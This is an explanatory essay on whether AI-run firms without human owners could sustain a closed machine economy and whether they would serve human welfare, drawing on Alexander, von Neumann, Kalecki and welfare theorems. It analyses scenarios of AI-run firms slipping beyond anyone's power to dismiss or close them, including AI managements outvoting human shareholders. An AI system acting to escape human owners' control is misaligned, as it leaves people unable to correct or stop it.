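# AI-run firms without human owners: whether they could last as an economic system, and what would tie them to human welfare

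## What a firm without human owners would be

An ownerless firm is a business in which no person, directly or through other firms, has a right to the profits or the power to replace the management. An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make the decisions, and it can have any owner or none. Legal scholars have imagined companies that are both since at least 1986. The idea also interests economists, because people own, manage, work in, lend to and buy from ordinary firms, and it is not obvious which of these roles require a person.

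### The battery company

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, sketched the idea in *Book Review* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post about *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book on an economy of emulated human brains. After readers doubted the idea, he expanded it in a second post there, *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He called that version "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land and warned that he might be misreading Land.

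A company that makes batteries for electric cars, for example, exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it has some purpose beyond profit. Its inventor believes that technology drives human progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a large yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother who buys one of the cars uses it to drive her child to soccer practice.

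Alexander then replaces the people. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the best, takes over from the inventor, robots take over from the workers, and a business-running algorithm takes over from the chief executive. All of this raises profits, so ordinary shareholders would approve. Next, an algorithm-controlled venture capital fund replaces the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials instead of into family cars. Finally, the same changes happen everywhere, until algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that supply other algorithm-run companies. Alexander called such an economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless," though it could open mines, lay railways and build factories, and would show every sign of growth that economies show now.

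He did not expect this future. He thought a superintelligent system would upend the world from inside the laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. The example is still very useful for analyzing the parts of a firm, and one detail deserves more attention than he gave it. In the book review, banks that lend money replace the shareholders, which leaves the company without an owner. In the later post, the shareholders are replaced by a fund that does own the company, and whether any human ultimately owns the fund is a further question.

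### What each person contributes

Workers bring scruples to a firm as well as labour, and they spend their wages on other firms' products. According to Slate Star Codex, a fully automated company would have no ethical qualms except those people had programmed into it. When robots replace the workers, the firm has nobody left who might refuse an order, and the workers no longer have those wages to spend.

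Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) divides a business decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results and setting the rewards. In a large company, managers propose and carry out decisions, while directors approve them, measure the results and set the rewards. This split provides a check on managers, who mostly spend other people's money and would otherwise be more likely to spend it in ways that suit themselves. The check remains if an AI chief executive reports to a human board. If one AI model fills both positions, the check may be worth very little, because an error that led the model to propose a bad factory could also lead it to approve one.

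*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control the firm and the right to its net earnings.

Suppose the battery company takes in $10 million in a year and owes $9 million to its suppliers, workers, lenders and the tax office. The remaining $1 million is profit, and whoever is entitled to it is the residual claimant, who also bears the losses in bad years. Fama and Jensen argue that this arrangement is useful because when one group absorbs the uncertainty, everyone else can accept a fixed payment and put less effort into watching the firm. Without a residual claimant, the profit stays in the company. Losses come out of the company's reserves and, once those run out, fall on its lenders and suppliers.

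An owner's right to control a firm can be quite limited. Shareholders may only elect the board at intervals and vote on a merger or on winding up the company. Hansmann notes that when shareholders are many and scattered, they use even these powers so weakly that managers in effect appoint themselves, but he still counts the shareholders as owners. Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (2024) adds a last resort, the shareholders' collective right to withdraw their capital and liquidate the company. That right is probably the biggest thing an ownerless firm lacks. If no one is entitled to close a company, it can carry on as long as it pays its bills, whether or not anybody still sees a reason for it to exist.

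Hansmann argues that the right to control a firm and the right to its earnings usually belong to the same people because those who control a firm but cannot keep its earnings have little reason to make those earnings large. He was writing about human managers, and the argument may not apply to software, which can pursue profit without receiving any. But someone still has to notice when the software is pursuing the wrong thing and have the power to replace it.

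Lenders supply capital in return for a promise of fixed payments. They have little say in the company while it keeps that promise, but they can seize its assets if it doesn't. In Hansmann's account, they are most vulnerable when they lend for many years, because the company can gamble with the money or pay it out to its owners, and leave the lenders with the losses if it goes bankrupt. The usual remedy is to make some of the suppliers of capital owners. A firm without owners has nobody to pay the money out to, but it can still gamble with it. An ordinary bank passes part of the interest it earns on to human savers, whereas the banks in Alexander's first version lend only to increase their own value, and no saver benefits.

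That leaves customers, who bring in the revenue and also decide which firms survive. In Fama and Jensen's theory, the form of organisation that survives is the one that delivers what customers demand at the lowest price while covering its costs. The theory applies equally well if the customer is another machine-run company, but then no person is using the product for its own sake.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

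In the simplest case, AI systems run the firm and people own it. Alexander's battery company is like this after the robots arrive and before the shareholders leave. AI systems do all the managing, but the profits go to people saving for retirement, who can vote the management out. The company forms that lawmakers in Argentina and Delaware were considering in 2026 would not be ownerless either. The Argentine bill would require a human administrator, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. The Delaware draft would require a member, either a person or another entity, who funds the company, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

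An AI-run firm can also have no owner and still sell to people. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined one in 1986, and *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells the story. An entrepreneur called Rupert Personless founds a company to make small widgets. It grows, hires staff, and sells shares to the public. The founders retire and professional managers take over. Then the company buys back all of its shares, fires all of its employees and hands the management to computers. It still makes widgets, enforces its contracts and property rights, donates to local charities and supports political candidates whose positions suit its business. Dan-Cohen used the story to test the idea that a corporation is a kind of person, and he argued that losing every human being made no important difference to the company's legal status. Economically, little changes for the customer, who presumably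 still gets a widget at a price worth paying.

Nonprofits are ownerless in a looser sense. Hansmann calls them ownerless, or "self-owned", because no one has both the right to control them and the right to keep their surplus. A charity's trustees control it but cannot keep its surplus. In the Personless Corporation, nobody has either right.

AI-run firms could also own one another in a circle. If firm A holds all the shares of firm B, B holds all the shares of C, and C holds all the shares of A, then every firm has an owner on paper, but dividends pass from A to C to B and back to A without reaching a person. The management of each firm answers to the management of another. Alexander supposed that any chain of ownership must end in human beings, "stockholders of last resort", but also asked whether this was right. A complete circle of ownership would be an exception.

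If the circle is incomplete, people can keep a full claim on the profits on paper while having almost no control over the firms. Suppose people hold 10 percent of the shares in each of the three firms, and the firms hold the other 90 percent. A pays a dividend of $100, of which people receive $10 and C receives $90. If C passes on its $90, people receive $9 and B receives $81, and so on around the circle. People receive 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which adds up to 10 / (1 − 0.9), or $100. They therefore end up with the whole dividend, provided that every firm passes on everything it gets. But people have only a tenth of the votes, and the AI managements can use the other nine tenths to decide to pass on nothing.

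The last case, the closed machine economy, is a set of AI-run firms that sell only to one another. It is defined by its lack of human buyers, and ownership matters only indirectly. If people owned the firms and spent their dividends, some firm would have to make what they bought, and the economy would no longer be closed.

| Case | Who gets the profit | Who can dismiss the management | Who buys |
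|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run, human-owned | Human shareholders | Human shareholders, through the board | People and other firms |
| AI-run, ownerless, selling to people | No one; the firm keeps it | No one, unless the firm fails to pay its debts | People |
| AI-run firms in a complete circle of ownership | Other firms in the circle | The AI managements of those firms | People, firms or both |
| Closed machine economy | The firms, or owners who never spend it | Depends on who owns the firms | Only other AI-run firms |

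### Use, money and harm

The closed economy lacks final consumption. When the mother drives to soccer practice, her trip is final consumption because she is using the car for its own sake, not to produce something else to sell. A mining company that puts the same battery into an ore truck is investing, because the truck helps produce other things. National accounts count both as output, so every truck, mine and railway in Alexander's peopleless economy would add to the total. Its growth figures could be excellent even though consumption was zero.

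Slate Star Codex blurs this distinction when it offers, as a sign that the economy is already drifting away from people, the claim that most consumers today are companies, governments and other organisations. That may be true of buyers, but a bakery that buys flour is not the final consumer, because somebody eats the bread. Any long supply chain involves sales between firms, so these sales don't show that an economy has left people behind unless the chain never reaches a person.

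Even when a product reaches a person, it may not meet a need, because sellers respond to willingness to pay, the most that a buyer would give for a good. This depends on the buyer's wealth as well as the buyer's need. A rich man might give $500 for a bottle of glacier water, while a poor family can offer only $2 for the clean water that would keep its children healthy. Alexander jokes that if the economy grew enormously and still had only a few billion human customers, it might end up fetching them glacier water from Pluto.

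An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price. If a battery plant lets solvent run into a river, fishermen downstream may lose their catch while the plant's accounts still look healthy. This can happen whoever owns the plant, but a human owner is one of the people the fishermen could shame, sue or persuade.

### Two questions

These distinctions lead to three views of AI-run firms, and Alexander's post contains part of each. The first is that a closed machine economy is possible, because firms that supply each other, such as a steel producer and a builder of mining robots, could keep trading even if no person bought anything. The second is that all production ultimately serves human wants, because the earliest firms had to sell to people, later firms sold to those firms, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves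 no one. The third is that firms pursue money rather than welfare, so even a company with human owners and customers can leave people worse off.

People who hold these views often talk past each other because some are asking whether such firms could last and others whether they would do people any good. A closed machine economy might run for centuries without benefiting anyone, while an ownerless firm that sold medicine below cost might do a great deal of good but soon go bankrupt. A profitable year is evidence about whether a firm can last, but little evidence about whether it made its money by curing people or by poisoning a river.

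"Good" here means good for humans, and not everyone accepts that limit. On Alexander's reading, Land does not regard an economy without people as a dystopia. Hanson objected to Alexander's verdict on a less extreme case, a population of emulated minds that do little except work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that many of the people we most admire are workaholics, and he saw no reason to call similar minds worthless. His argument is about whether the workers' own lives have value. It would apply to AI-run firms only if their software had experiences, and even then it would not show what humans would gain from such firms.

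The claim that a machine economy could sustain itself is about whether it would last, and someone can believe it while thinking the result would be terrible. The claim that firms pursue money is about human welfare, and it applies whether or not the firms last. Only the claim that production serves human wants connects the two questions, because it implies that a firm of no use to people will eventually run out of buyers. If that is right, the market would do much to keep AI-run firms useful to people, but otherwise people would need another way to control the firms.

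## The view that a machine economy could sustain itself

People who doubt that machines could run an economy by themselves usually ask who would buy the output. O'Reilly's *AI and the Next Economy* states that "demand requires broadly distributed purchasing power." The opposite view is that firms are customers too. A firm earns money by selling to other firms and spends it on what those firms make, so demand could continue even if people bought nothing.

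### Steel and robots

In the smallest example, from Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to mine steel (a simplification, since real miners dig up ore). Each company sells its product for money, or for the other company's product if that is cheap enough. He thought the pair could form a stable loop and fill the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anybody else wanted either.

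Suppose one robot produces 3 tonnes of steel in a period and then wears out, and 2 tonnes of steel make one robot in the next period. The robot maker must get at least 2 tonnes for each robot to replace the steel it used. The steel company can pay up to 3 tonnes for a robot without losing on the deal. At any price between 2 and 3 tonnes, both companies gain, and if they invest the surplus in more steel and robots, both grow.

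### Von Neumann's expanding economy

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), an argument he first presented at Princeton in 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy of this kind can grow and what prices would support that growth. His model consists of goods and processes. Each process uses up some goods during a period and yields others at the end, in fixed proportions, so doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. Goods can be used to make one another, as steel and robots are.

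Von Neumann looked for a state in which every part of the economy grows in step. Two numbers describe it. The growth factor, α, is the multiple by which all output rises each period. The interest factor, β, is what a loan of $1 grows to in a period, so that 5 percent interest gives a β of 1.05. The state has to meet two conditions:

- For every good, α × (the amount that all processes use) ≤ (the amount that all processes produce).
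- For every process, β × (the cost of its inputs) ≥ (the value of its outputs).

Under the first condition, firms cannot use more of a good than the economy has made. If they cannot use all of it, its price falls to zero. Under the second, no process earns more than the going rate of interest, because firms would otherwise adopt it and bid up the price of its inputs. If a process earns less, nobody runs it. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α and β are equal. The available technology alone determines their value, which is also the fastest growth physically possible.

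For the loop, let *x* be the number of robots mining and *z* the number of new robots in production. Next period's miners must come from this period's new robots, so αx ≤ z. Next period's robot production needs 2αz tonnes of steel, and this period's miners supply 3x, so 2αz ≤ 3x. Together, these give 2α² ≤ 3. The highest possible growth factor α is therefore the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, or 22 percent growth per period.

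The prices follow from the second condition. If steel costs $100 a tonne, a robot has to cost about $245. The steel company pays $245 for a robot and sells the steel it produces for $300, while the robot maker pays $200 for steel and sells the robot for $245. Both earn about 22 percent, so neither has any reason to move into the other's business.

| Start of period | Robots for sale | Tonnes of steel for sale | What each firm pays the other |
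|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 245 | $24,495 |
| 2 | 122 | 300 | $30,000 |
| 3 | 150 | 367 | $36,742 |
| 4 | 184 | 450 | $45,000 |
| 5 | 225 | 551 | $55,114 |

The last column shows who buys the output. In every period, the steel company and the robot maker each earn exactly enough from sales to buy everything the other has for sale. Nothing is left over for an outside customer to buy, and neither firm runs short of money without one.

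Whether the loop can grow depends on its technology. If a robot mined exactly 2 tonnes, the economy would stay the same size. At 1.8 tonnes it would shrink by about 5 percent a period, because replacing the robots would take more steel than they could mine. Von Neumann allowed for this case, remarking that the available processes "may really be unproductive." Taking goods out of the economy also slows its growth. Withdrawing 10 percent of the steel and robots each period cuts growth from 22 percent to 10 percent, and withdrawing about 18 percent stops it. In this economy, then, the firms would expand faster if people consumed none of the output.

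Von Neumann's assumptions come close to describing an economy without people, though he did not write about one. Workers consume only the necessities of life, which he counted as inputs to production, like coal, and all income beyond that is reinvested. Replacing the workers with robots would swap bread for electricity on the list of inputs and leave the proof unchanged. This is probably the best argument for the view. A standard model of economic growth has had no final consumption since 1932, and it has a consistent set of prices. Sahil Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (August 2026) takes up the same problem under the name "demand closure".

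*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) starts from a similar list of processes, borrowed from the economist Leonid Kantorovich, but defines the economy's purpose as consumption weighted by price and derives the prices from what human consumers will pay. On that definition, an engine that only car makers buy has no price of its own, and in a closed machine economy no good would have one. Firms could still use von Neumann's prices to tell a profitable process from an unprofitable one, but those prices would not show whether anyone was better off. A robot's price of $245, for example, would reflect the steel it could help produce.

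### Machines making machines

Economists were arguing about this long before anyone proposed AI-run firms. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky (1865–1919) was an economist from the Russian Empire who also drew up his own model of socialism, as Nenovsky recounts in *Place of Labor and Labor Theory in Tugan Baranovsky's Theoretical System*. From 1894 onwards, he argued that capitalism could keep growing even if people consumed less and less. He reasoned that every new product gives its owner the means to buy another. If the branches of industry expand in the right proportions, everything can be sold, and total demand can rise while total consumption falls. He attributed crises to industries growing in the wrong proportions, not to people's poverty.

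The Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg quoted him at length and criticized him scathingly in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She wrote that his whole proof was a copy of Marx's numerical tables of a growing economy with different figures. Such a table can be extended indefinitely on paper, but that is no evidence that real capitalists will do what it requires. She thought they could not, because they would see no final market for the extra goods and so have no reason to invest, unless they could sell to buyers outside the capitalist system, such as peasant farmers or colonies.

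Tugan-Baranovsky offered one piece of real-world evidence, which was that mining and machinery were growing faster than consumer goods industries in every industrial country. Luxemburg accepted the fact but not his explanation. She quoted the socialist Karl Kautsky, who pointed out that a peasant household once grew flax and made its own linen, whereas hundreds of firms might now help make a single shirt, supplying raw cotton, rails, steam engines and railway trucks. Production has more stages, but it still serves consumers. She added that a socialist economy run entirely for human needs would show the same pattern, probably more strongly. She and Kautsky seem right on this point, and a boom in chips, power stations and data centres would be no better evidence that an economy was ceasing to serve human needs.

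Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, thought Luxemburg had rejected too much when she rejected Tugan-Baranovsky's theory. Growing production raises the incomes of capitalists and workers and adds to the stock of machinery, so it creates much of its own market. But Bukharin counted consumption among the parts of the economy that must be in the right proportion to each other. If car workers cannot afford bread, bakers will have unsold loaves and won't order new ovens. In an economy with no workers or bakers, though, that particular proportion would not exist.

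The Polish economist Michał Kalecki (1971) settled much of the dispute. He thought Tugan-Baranovsky was right that the proportions exist. Firms can sell everything they make, however little people consume, if they invest enough. Such investment can also make sense for firms, because producing coal and steel to produce more coal and steel is as sensible as baking bread if it is profitable. Kalecki called this a lasting contribution, but he thought Tugan-Baranovsky was wrong to treat a possible outcome as the actual one without explaining why capitalists would keep investing at the required rate.

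Kalecki's own example shows how easily firms might stop investing enough to sustain growth. Suppose an economy's capital stock grows by 4 percent a year and another 3 percent wears out, so firms have to invest 7 percent of the stock annually. As long as they do, their goods sell and the investment looks justified. Now suppose they become slightly more cautious and invest 6 percent, which cuts investment by about 14 percent. Makers of machinery lay off workers, who buy less, and capitalists cut their spending in line with their profits, until all incomes have fallen by about 14 percent. With goods unsold, firms no longer want to invest even 6 percent. Nothing in the system pulls growth back to 4 percent, and the economy may settle at zero growth.

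Luxemburg's objection is stronger than it first appears. The abstract of *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) presents her theory as one of too little investment, though readers have usually seen it as one of too little consumption. If so, she and Kalecki identified the same weakness but differed over the remedy. Kalecki thought that she exaggerated the role of outside markets, since only the excess of exports over imports adds to demand. He looked instead to new technology, which gives firms a reason to invest because it offers them an advantage over those that invested earlier. He also thought that arms orders, when governments paid for them by borrowing or by taxing profits, had done much to sustain demand in the capitalism of his time.

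### Would AI managers invest enough?

The steel and robot firms are an extreme case of Kalecki's problem, because each firm's revenue comes entirely from the other's investment. If both spent a seventh less than they earned and prices stayed the same, growth would drop from 22 percent to 5, and a seventh of the steel and robots would go unsold. A manager who took the unsold stock as a warning would cut spending again. If the firms left more than about 18 percent of their revenue unspent, output would fall.

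There are reasons to expect AI managers to do better than Kalecki's capitalists. An ownerless firm has nobody who would rather spend the profits on personal luxuries, and it can use money only to buy inputs, now or later. Its software might also follow a fixed rule of spending everything it earns. Alexander's two companies come close to following such a rule, because each has a standing offer to accept the other's product in payment.

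AI-run firms might also find it easier to coordinate. The problem Kalecki raised arises because capitalists decide separately, and he admitted that if they invested as a class they might do what Tugan-Baranovsky prescribed. *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020), which discusses the same essay, says a tacit pact among capitalists is possible in principle. Firms run by copies of one AI model would be well placed to make such a pact, because each could predict fairly well what the others would do. But their similarity could also do harm, because if the model mistook a slow month for the start of a slump, every firm would cut back at the same time.

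The remaining motive for saving is caution, since a firm without owners still needs reserves to survive a bad period. Kalecki's slump begins when firms become only slightly more cautious. Falling prices could help. If steel and robots both became a seventh cheaper, the reduced spending would buy all of them. But debts don't fall with prices, and a firm that had borrowed at the old prices might go bankrupt before it benefited. Whether AI managers would invest enough depends on how they are built and how much they borrow, which von Neumann's equations leave out.

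Some recent warnings about AI and demand have the same structure. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes automation moving income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners of capital, who already have most of what they want. Demand could then collapse and shrink the economy. This would happen only if the owners left the money idle, because spending it on factories would sustain demand. Fortune (2026) made a related criticism of the research firm Citrini's "ghost GDP" scenario, saying it assumes that the wages lost to AI leave the economy for good. Imas's argument gives good reason to fear a severe slump during the transition to a machine economy, but it doesn't show that such an economy could not work once established.

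The blogger Ralph Mao, in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, gives a different reason why people might be indispensable. He argues that investment ends when it stops earning a return, and that people have kept those returns coming. Cars, for example, did little for other industries directly, but they made people more mobile, and mobile people made everything else more productive. This fits well with Kalecki's reliance on new technology, because a loop with fixed methods has nothing to restart it after a slump, so someone has to keep inventing better robots. A closed machine economy would stagnate if only people can do that. If AI systems can do it, they could take over the role that Mao gives to consumers, and his objection would be much weaker.

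### What the loop leaves out

A loop of two goods is easy to close because it involves so few inputs. Von Neumann assumed unlimited natural resources and labour. At 22 percent growth a period, the steel company would be mining 57 times as much ore after 20 periods and more than 600 million times as much after 100, which no planet could supply. Growth would have to slow, but an economy that stopped growing could still last a long time by recycling its scrap.

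Missing parts are likely to cause trouble sooner. In *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), which applies the model to physics and biology, the bottlenecks are the goods whose supply can grow most slowly, and they limit the rate at which all goods can grow together. Suppose that each robot also needs a control chip, and that the supply of chips can rise by only 3 percent a period. Then the number of robots can rise by only 3 percent, however much steel there is. If the chip factory needs human technicians, the robot maker has to earn something that technicians will accept as pay. Some firm must then sell to people, so the economy is no longer closed.

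QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* calls a set of goods independent if firms can produce everything in the set without using anything from outside it. Steel and robots are an independent set in the example. A closed machine economy could exist if, among all goods and processes, there were an independent set that required no human labour and had a growth factor of at least 1. Whether there is one is more a question for engineers than for economists, and answering it would take data on thousands of inputs. The goods a machine economy would need are not an independent set today, because people still repair the machines, staff the chip plants and drive to the mines. Each job that AI systems and robots learn to do brings the set closer to independence.

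Repair can greatly affect the growth factor. Von Neumann accounted for wear by treating a machine at each age as a separate good, so a one-period-old robot is a different good from a new one. If each robot in the loop mined 3 tonnes in a second period before wearing out, the growth factor would rise from 1.22 to about 1.57. Robots that broke down early because no machine could fix them might fail to replace themselves. A machine economy would need robots that could repair other robots, including the repair robots.

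Money hardly matters while growth is perfectly balanced, since the two firms owe each other equal sums and could swap goods. *Economic growth and price equilibrium* leaves interest out of its version of the model on the grounds that von Neumann's economy involves no borrowing and only relative prices count. But an actual economy would seldom be in balance. If it started with 100 robots and no steel, it would have 300 tonnes of steel and no robots after one period, 150 robots and no steel after two, and so on, with one firm idle in every period. It would still grow by 50 percent every two periods, as before. But when the first 300 tonnes were ready, the robot maker would have made no sales and could not pay for them. The steel company would have to hand over its entire output on credit, in exchange for a promise of robots.

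Someone has to enforce that promise. The robot maker could keep the steel and deliver nothing, and people or other firms could seize the mine. If human courts and police enforce it, they will presumably want taxes, which count towards the 18 percent that the loop can lose without shrinking. The two firms could also merge, but they would still need guards even though they no longer needed a contract. Alexander wondered whether very capable companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, though he declined to speculate about what it would contain. These costs don't show that a machine economy is impossible, but they mean that its growth factor must be comfortably above 1 before it pays for its own security, and a two-good example cannot provide that figure.

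### How a loop might begin

Whether such loops could exist is a separate question from how they would start, and Alexander expected them to arise only by accident. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that trade, at least, may not need anyone to order it. The experiment put AI agents in an environment where resources were scarce, agents needed energy to keep operating, and productive work improved their later prospects. Without any economic instructions, the agents produced things, exchanged resources, gave one another temporary support and bargained over access to opportunities. However, starting to trade in a simulation is much easier than starting a steel industry. The scarcity and the opportunities were also built into the environment, and AI agents trained on human writing have presumably encountered the idea of trade before.

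However, a machine economy could develop out of the existing one. Steel mills already use machines made of steel, and the ore for that steel came from mines that also use steel machines. People built this loop for good reasons, as part of an economy that also makes cars and washing machines. If human labour gradually dropped out of the loop, and the share of output going to people dwindled for some other reason, the remaining firms could keep supplying each other without anyone ever having decided to pay for a pointless economy.

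*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes a similar end state, in which people earn little and own nothing, or are gone, and demand shrinks to what firms spend on investment. Such an economy would serve no purpose, but it could come about because competition favours the firms that grow fastest. The paper leaves open whether firms that each maximise their own growth would also maximise the growth of the whole economy, which is a version of Kalecki's doubt.

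People might also still exist but have no role in the more productive part of the economy. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models humans and AI systems as agents who trade with one another, and finds some stable outcomes in which the more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to the less capable ones. What people gain depends partly on who sells to whom, as well as on how productive the AI systems are. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, imagines large companies competing for the business of AI agents while most people are "simply not needed." His scenario still has a small elite of owners living in luxury, so it is not quite a closed economy. But the table of steel and robots suggests that the economy would not depend on the elite's spending.

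### Would it be pointless?

Alexander concluded that such an economy, which would serve no human purposes, would be pointless however fast it grew. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar society, with astonishing technology but no conscious beings left to benefit from it, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. His concern was the absence of consciousness rather than of human purposes, so by his standard an economy of conscious machines might have plenty of value even with no humans in it.

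Growth figures cannot be used to decide between them. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), GDP records production and was never a theory of what is valuable. Repairs after a cyberattack can add to GDP, but unpaid care within families does not. The paper proposes keeping GDP and adding accounts that measure how far people flourish. Under that approach, growth that leaves society worse off does not count as progress.

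An economy can also have an aim other than anyone's enjoyment. Alexander imagined a rich philanthropist setting up an automated charity to support research in mathematics. If it outlived its founder and everyone else, mines and factories might keep running so that machines could prove theorems. Some people would find that worthwhile, and others would find it as empty as the steel and the robots. One of his readers, who used the name Graeme, doubted that a brilliant AI would settle for production as an end in itself, since it could surely think of a better use for the resources. That may be too hopeful, because a system can run a steel company very well without ever questioning whether the company should exist, and competition may not reward systems that question this.

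The hardest case to judge is one in which the machines have experiences. Von Neumann's accounts list a worker's bread as an input, just as a slaveholder's accounts could list food for slaves beside feed for mules, but the food still mattered to the people who ate it. Electricity for a conscious robot would likewise appear in the accounts as a cost of making steel, and it might also be good for the robot. The accounts would be the same whether or not the robots were conscious, so an economist could know every price and growth rate and still be unable to tell whether the economy was pointless. Conscious robots might also suffer while they worked, and then an economy that grew by 22 percent a period would increase the suffering at the same rate.

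## The view that production always serves human wants

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production," and thought this so obvious that trying to prove it would be absurd. According to Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production*, which reprints the passage, he was attacking mercantilism, the dominant trade policy of his time, for almost constantly sacrificing consumers to producers. Smith was therefore describing what production ought to do, and he believed that British policy often directed it elsewhere. To show that production always serves human wants, one would also have to show that something keeps firms working for consumers even when nobody intends it, including firms with no people in them.

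### How firms begin

In the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander looked for an answer in history, starting from a world with people but no firms. The first firm, say a bakery, can sell only to people. A mill can then open to sell flour to the bakery, and a workshop to make millstones for the mill. Each new firm needs an existing customer, so every chain of sales leads back to someone eating bread. Two firms that served only each other would have no such customer at the start, so somebody would have to pay to set them up. Alexander thought a very rich person could do this but saw no reason why anyone would want to. He thought companies would do it only by accident, since they exist to meet demand and there would be no demand for such a pair.

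He reasoned in the same way that because people had to fund the first company, humans remain the ultimate stockholders however many other companies it invests in. His reader Graeme added that consumers would be harder to replace than managers or investors, because there were 7 billion of them. Even if AI made nearly all of them economically obsolete, the few million who owned the first AI systems would be exceptionally rich and would still want things.

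This is a good argument about how firms begin, but a firm can outlive the reason for founding it. If the workshop also sells millstones to a factory that grinds ore, it can stay open after the bakery and the mill have closed. The existing loop of steel mills and mines could lose its human buyers in the same way. The chain of ownership can break too, as it did when the Personless Corporation bought back its shares. So history makes it unlikely that anyone will build a closed machine economy on purpose, but existing firms could still become one. To rule that out, the view needs a mechanism that operates all the time, and prices are the obvious candidate.

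### The first welfare theorem

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu gave this mechanism its modern mathematical form in the 1950s. Debreu (2013), in *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum*, a 1954 paper that Cambridge University Press later put online, describes two states of an economy. In an equilibrium, no consumer can become better off without spending more, and no producer can make a larger profit. In a Pareto optimum, no consumer can become better off unless another becomes worse off. The first welfare theorem connects them: every competitive equilibrium is a Pareto optimum. It needs several assumptions:

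- Everything that people care about has a market and a price, so there are no unpriced side effects such as pollution.
- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- Buyers know what they are getting and have settled preferences.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a new arrangement of the economy would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she spends now, because otherwise she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as the old one, because anyone who could get something equally good for less would have spent the difference on something even better. At current prices, then, the new baskets cost more in total than the old ones. But firms already make the largest profits they can, so no way of running them could produce goods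 worth more at those prices, and the new arrangement is impossible.

This proof doesn't depend on what managers want or whether they are human. A bakery run by software designed only to maximize profit would still bake the bread people were willing to pay for. AI could also bring real markets closer to the ideal. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI agents that compare prices and research products to make trading much easier, which would remove some of the friction that the theorem ignores.

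The first welfare theorem rules out waste, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a decent share. If one man owns all the land and his thousand neighbours own nothing, an equilibrium in which he stocks up on champagne while they starve can be Pareto optimal, because feeding them would leave him with less champagne. According to the second welfare theorem, which requires further assumptions, society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then leaving the rest to the market, but the theorem doesn't give anyone a reason to redistribute.

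The guarantee can also fail if the economy has no final period. In models where generations follow one another forever, an economy can keep adding machines past the point where more machines increase anyone's consumption, even though every market clears. This matters here because von Neumann's economy, which reinvests everything, also has no final period in which someone consumes the proceeds.

### Planning a fully automated economy

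*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, a July 2026 paper by the computer scientist David McAllester, applies the mathematics of prices to an economy in which no human works or manages. McAllester gives that economy the goal of maximising consumption weighted by price. He compares buying to voting, because people influence what the economy makes through what they buy. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because rich people have more votes and poor people have more urgent needs. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he leaves fairness out of the model.

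McAllester's model adds a fixed supply of natural resources, which he calls the endowment, to a list of processes like von Neumann's. The amount of any good left over for consumers is:

- net output = endowment + the sum, over all processes, of (rate of the process) × (output per unit − input per unit)

A good's net output cannot be negative. If it is zero, other firms have used up the whole supply and consumers get none. McAllester calls such goods internal, like the engine that only car makers buy.

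Because consumers put no price on an internal good, the managers of an engine factory need some other way to tell whether their engines are worth making. Kantorovich, a Soviet economist, found a solution in 1939 while looking for ways to plan production, and he won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1975. He worked out what are now known as shadow prices, the values of intermediate goods calculated from what they add to final output. In McAllester's version, a production plan is optimal, in the sense that no small change would improve it, if and only if shadow prices exist that meet two conditions:

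- Every process in use breaks even.
- No unused process would make a profit.

Kantorovich's result is useful to both planners and believers in free markets. A central computer could calculate the best plan for the whole economy, or thousands of separate managers could each look at prices, expand what makes a profit and shut down what makes a loss. Under an optimal plan, the managers would have nothing to change. McAllester finds it ironic that a Soviet planner generally gets the credit for showing that competing agents produce most efficiently.

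### Ore, engines and cars

Suppose an economy has 100 units of ore. It takes 2 units to make an engine, and an engine plus 3 more units to make a car, which people buy for 10. Each car therefore uses 5 units of ore, so the economy can make 20 cars.

One more unit of ore would make a fifth of a car, which is worth 2, so the shadow price of ore is 2. An engine contains 2 units of ore, so its shadow price is 4. At these prices, the engine maker spends 4 on ore and sells the engine for 4. The car maker spends 4 on the engine and 6 on ore, and sells the car for 10. Both break even, as Kantorovich's conditions require.

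Suppose an engineer designs a robot that nobody wants, and building it takes an engine and 1 unit of ore. A firm that made the robot would spend 6 and get nothing back. Its managers could see that they should stop without knowing anything about human wants. The loss is 6 because the same 3 units of ore could have gone into cars, where people value them at 6.

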